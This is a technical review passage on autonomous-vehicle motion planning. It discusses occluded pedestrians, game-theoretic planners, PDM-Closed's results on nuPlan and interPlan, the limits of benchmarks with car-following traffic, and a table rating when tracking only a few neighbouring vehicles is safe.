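No ranking can include a pedestrian whom the sensors haven't detected. Suppose someone steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, and the car takes 0.2 seconds to respond and brakes at 8 m/s². It can stop in time from 40 km/h, but from 50 km/h it would still be travelling at about 32 km/h when it reached the pedestrian. The car must therefore slow down before it detects a pedestrian to include in the game.

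A car that always plans for somebody behind every obstacle could have to drive very slowly through a city. Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-Aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, reduce this caution by modelling what the car will be able to do once it detects the other road user. They set up a game against a hidden opponent who tries to cause a crash. The solution gives the set of starting states from which the car can always avoid the crash, and the planner keeps the car within that set. The car can drive faster when its route will soon give it a better view, because it will have more time to react.

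The behaviour of visible drivers also gives clues about hidden agents. If a car in the next lane brakes for no apparent reason, there may be a pedestrian in front of it. Qiu and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *Inferring Occluded Agent Behavior in Dynamic Games from Noise Corrupted Observations*, estimate where a hidden agent might be by finding the game that best explains how the visible agents move. In their simulations, planning for the possible hidden agent was safer than ignoring it. A planner would lose this clue if it ignored the braking car altogether, so it should keep observing cars that it leaves out of the game.

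A planner can account for a pedestrian too late even when the pedestrian is visible. The interPlan benchmark includes ten scenes in which people cross unexpectedly at places such as bus stops. Hallgarten and colleagues tested a planner that checked only two seconds ahead, and in two of these scenes a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that range. A simpler planner that only followed the car or person ahead scored better across the ten scenes, with 66 compared with 48.

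### Tests that can't reveal the failure

A planner can ignore interaction and still do very well in tests. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe a planner called PDM-Closed, which is mostly built from the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead. It plans in four steps:

1. It forecasts that every other road user will keep its current velocity.
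2. It uses the car-following formula to generate 15 candidate paths, with five target speeds and three positions across the lane.
3. It simulates each candidate for four seconds and scores it for safety, progress and comfort.
4. It follows the best one, or makes an emergency stop if even that would cause a collision within two seconds.

It can't change lanes and doesn't model how other agents might respond to the ego vehicle. A version with a learned component for predicting the later part of the path won the 2023 challenge on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the winner scored 0.895, while an entry that combined machine learning with game theory came fourth with 0.829.

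This doesn't show that interaction is unimportant, because the other vehicles in nuPlan's reactive tests also use the Intelligent Driver Model. They react to whoever is ahead in their lane, so a planner gains little by predicting more complicated responses. In Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, Hallgarten and colleagues examined 51 where PDM-Closed scored below 60%. Twenty involved faults in the simulation, eight involved unrealistic behaviour by other vehicles, and 13 involved basic driving errors. The rest were six collisions with pedestrians and four collisions at merges. None of the 51 scenes required an interactive lane change.

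PDM-Closed did much worse on tests that included such manoeuvres. The table uses results from Distelzweig and colleagues and from a newer benchmark by Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. All scores are out of 100, but the scoring differs between tests, so only scores in the same row are directly comparable.

| Test | Simulated traffic | PDM-Closed | Best planner compared |
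|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, mostly routine driving | Car-following rule | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| Test14-hard, difficult recorded scenes | Car-following rule | 75.2 | 83.0 |
| interPlan, all scenes | Car-following rule | 41.9 | 60.1 |
| interPlan, lane changes | Car-following rule | 61.6 | 84.5 |
| interPlan, lane changes | Learned from human driving | 54.1 | 70.0 |
| 2026 benchmark, random scenes | Car-following rule | 63.9 | 69.1 |
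| 2026 benchmark, interactive scenes | Car-following rule | 24.1 | 57.1 |

Even a score of about 62 on lane changes is misleading, because in the original interPlan tests PDM-Closed avoided every collision in these scenes but never reached the correct lane.

Part of this gap arises because PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, not because it ignores interaction. To separate the two causes, Distelzweig and colleagues tested an extended version that can change lanes but still predicts that every other agent will keep a constant velocity. In the lane-change scenes with car-following traffic, adding the game raised this version's score only from 84.07 to 84.53. With traffic learned from human driving, it raised the score from 63.40 to 70.03. Reasoning about reactions therefore seems to help when other drivers behave more like people. But this test had only 30 scenes, and in random everyday scenes with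 the same learned traffic, the game-based planner scored lower than the version without a game (86.50 versus 89.50).

The two harder benchmarks also somewhat favour other planners over PDM-Closed. Test14-hard contains the 20 scenes of each type, out of 100 tested, on which PDM-Closed performed worst. The interactive scenes in the 2026 benchmark were selected with a preference for cases where the car must turn or change lanes, and a planner that doesn't reach its goal scores zero. Nie and colleagues report a much higher interPlan score for PDM-Closed, 69.64, but only 41.61 for PDM-Hybrid, which should drive almost identically, so the difference probably comes from how they ran or scored the test.

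The ranking of planners depends on the traffic model, even among the more realistic learned models. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the car-following traffic on Test14-hard with a learned model. PDM-Closed fell from 75.19 to 67.33, while Diffusion-Planner, which learned from human driving, rose from 68.83 to 75.70. But with the learned traffic that Distelzweig and colleagues used, PDM-Closed scored 73.99 and Diffusion-Planner only 63.09.

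The scoring can also affect the result. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) argues that some measures compare a planner with the recorded human driver and penalise it for choosing differently, even if its choice is just as good.

The benchmark by Peng and colleagues has its own neighbour rule. It ranks vehicles by distance, relative speed and difference in heading, and lets only the highest-ranked ones react. The rest repeat their recorded movements. This saves computing time, but the excluded vehicles can't respond to the ego vehicle or pass a disturbance on, so the test can't reveal failures that depend on a chain of reactions through them.

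A planner that observes many neighbours can still do badly among unfamiliar drivers. In the 2026 benchmark, one self-play policy received the positions and movements of the 31 nearest agents. In the interactive scenes, it scored 59.45 when a similar self-play policy drove the other cars, 45.08 with car-following traffic, and 37.07 with recorded traffic that couldn't react. The policy observed enough neighbours, but it had been trained with cars that behaved differently.

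In better tests, a car left out of the planner's model would brake or swerve, and every other car would be able to react. Researchers would also need to measure delays and hard braking well behind the ego vehicle, because tracking only that vehicle would miss the traffic waves it causes.

### When a small neighbour set is safe

The ratings below assume that the planner still tracks the vehicles it leaves out and uses forecasts to avoid them.

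| Conditions | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Following in one lane, with room to brake | Safe for the ego vehicle | PDM-Closed scored 92 on mostly routine driving (Dauner and colleagues) |
| Same-direction traffic in which everybody keeps the required distance | Safe | The pairwise argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which fails if drivers follow too closely |
| A long line of cars with short time gaps | Doubtful for the ego vehicle, unsafe for traffic flow behind | The ring-road jam of Sugiyama and colleagues, and the seven unstable cruise controllers tested by Gunter and colleagues |
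| A merge where the other driver may not have noticed the ego vehicle | Doubtful; unsafe if the plan depends on that driver yielding | Lane-change collisions in interPlan (Hallgarten and colleagues) |
| Two nearby cars that may get in each other's way | Doubtful if the planner scores each car separately | Two-car attacks made the worst results worse (Nie and colleagues) |
| A dense crowd moving in all directions | Unsafe with a few nearest neighbours | The 25-agent simulations by Chahine and colleagues, and the freezing robot if the planner treats everyone else as an obstacle |
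| Three or more aircraft that can't stop | Unsafe if the planner only checks pairs | The reachability analysis of Chen and colleagues |
| Blocked views near parked vehicles or crossings | Unsafe unless the car slows down for people it can't see | The stopping distances above, and the hidden-opponent game of Zhang and Fisac |
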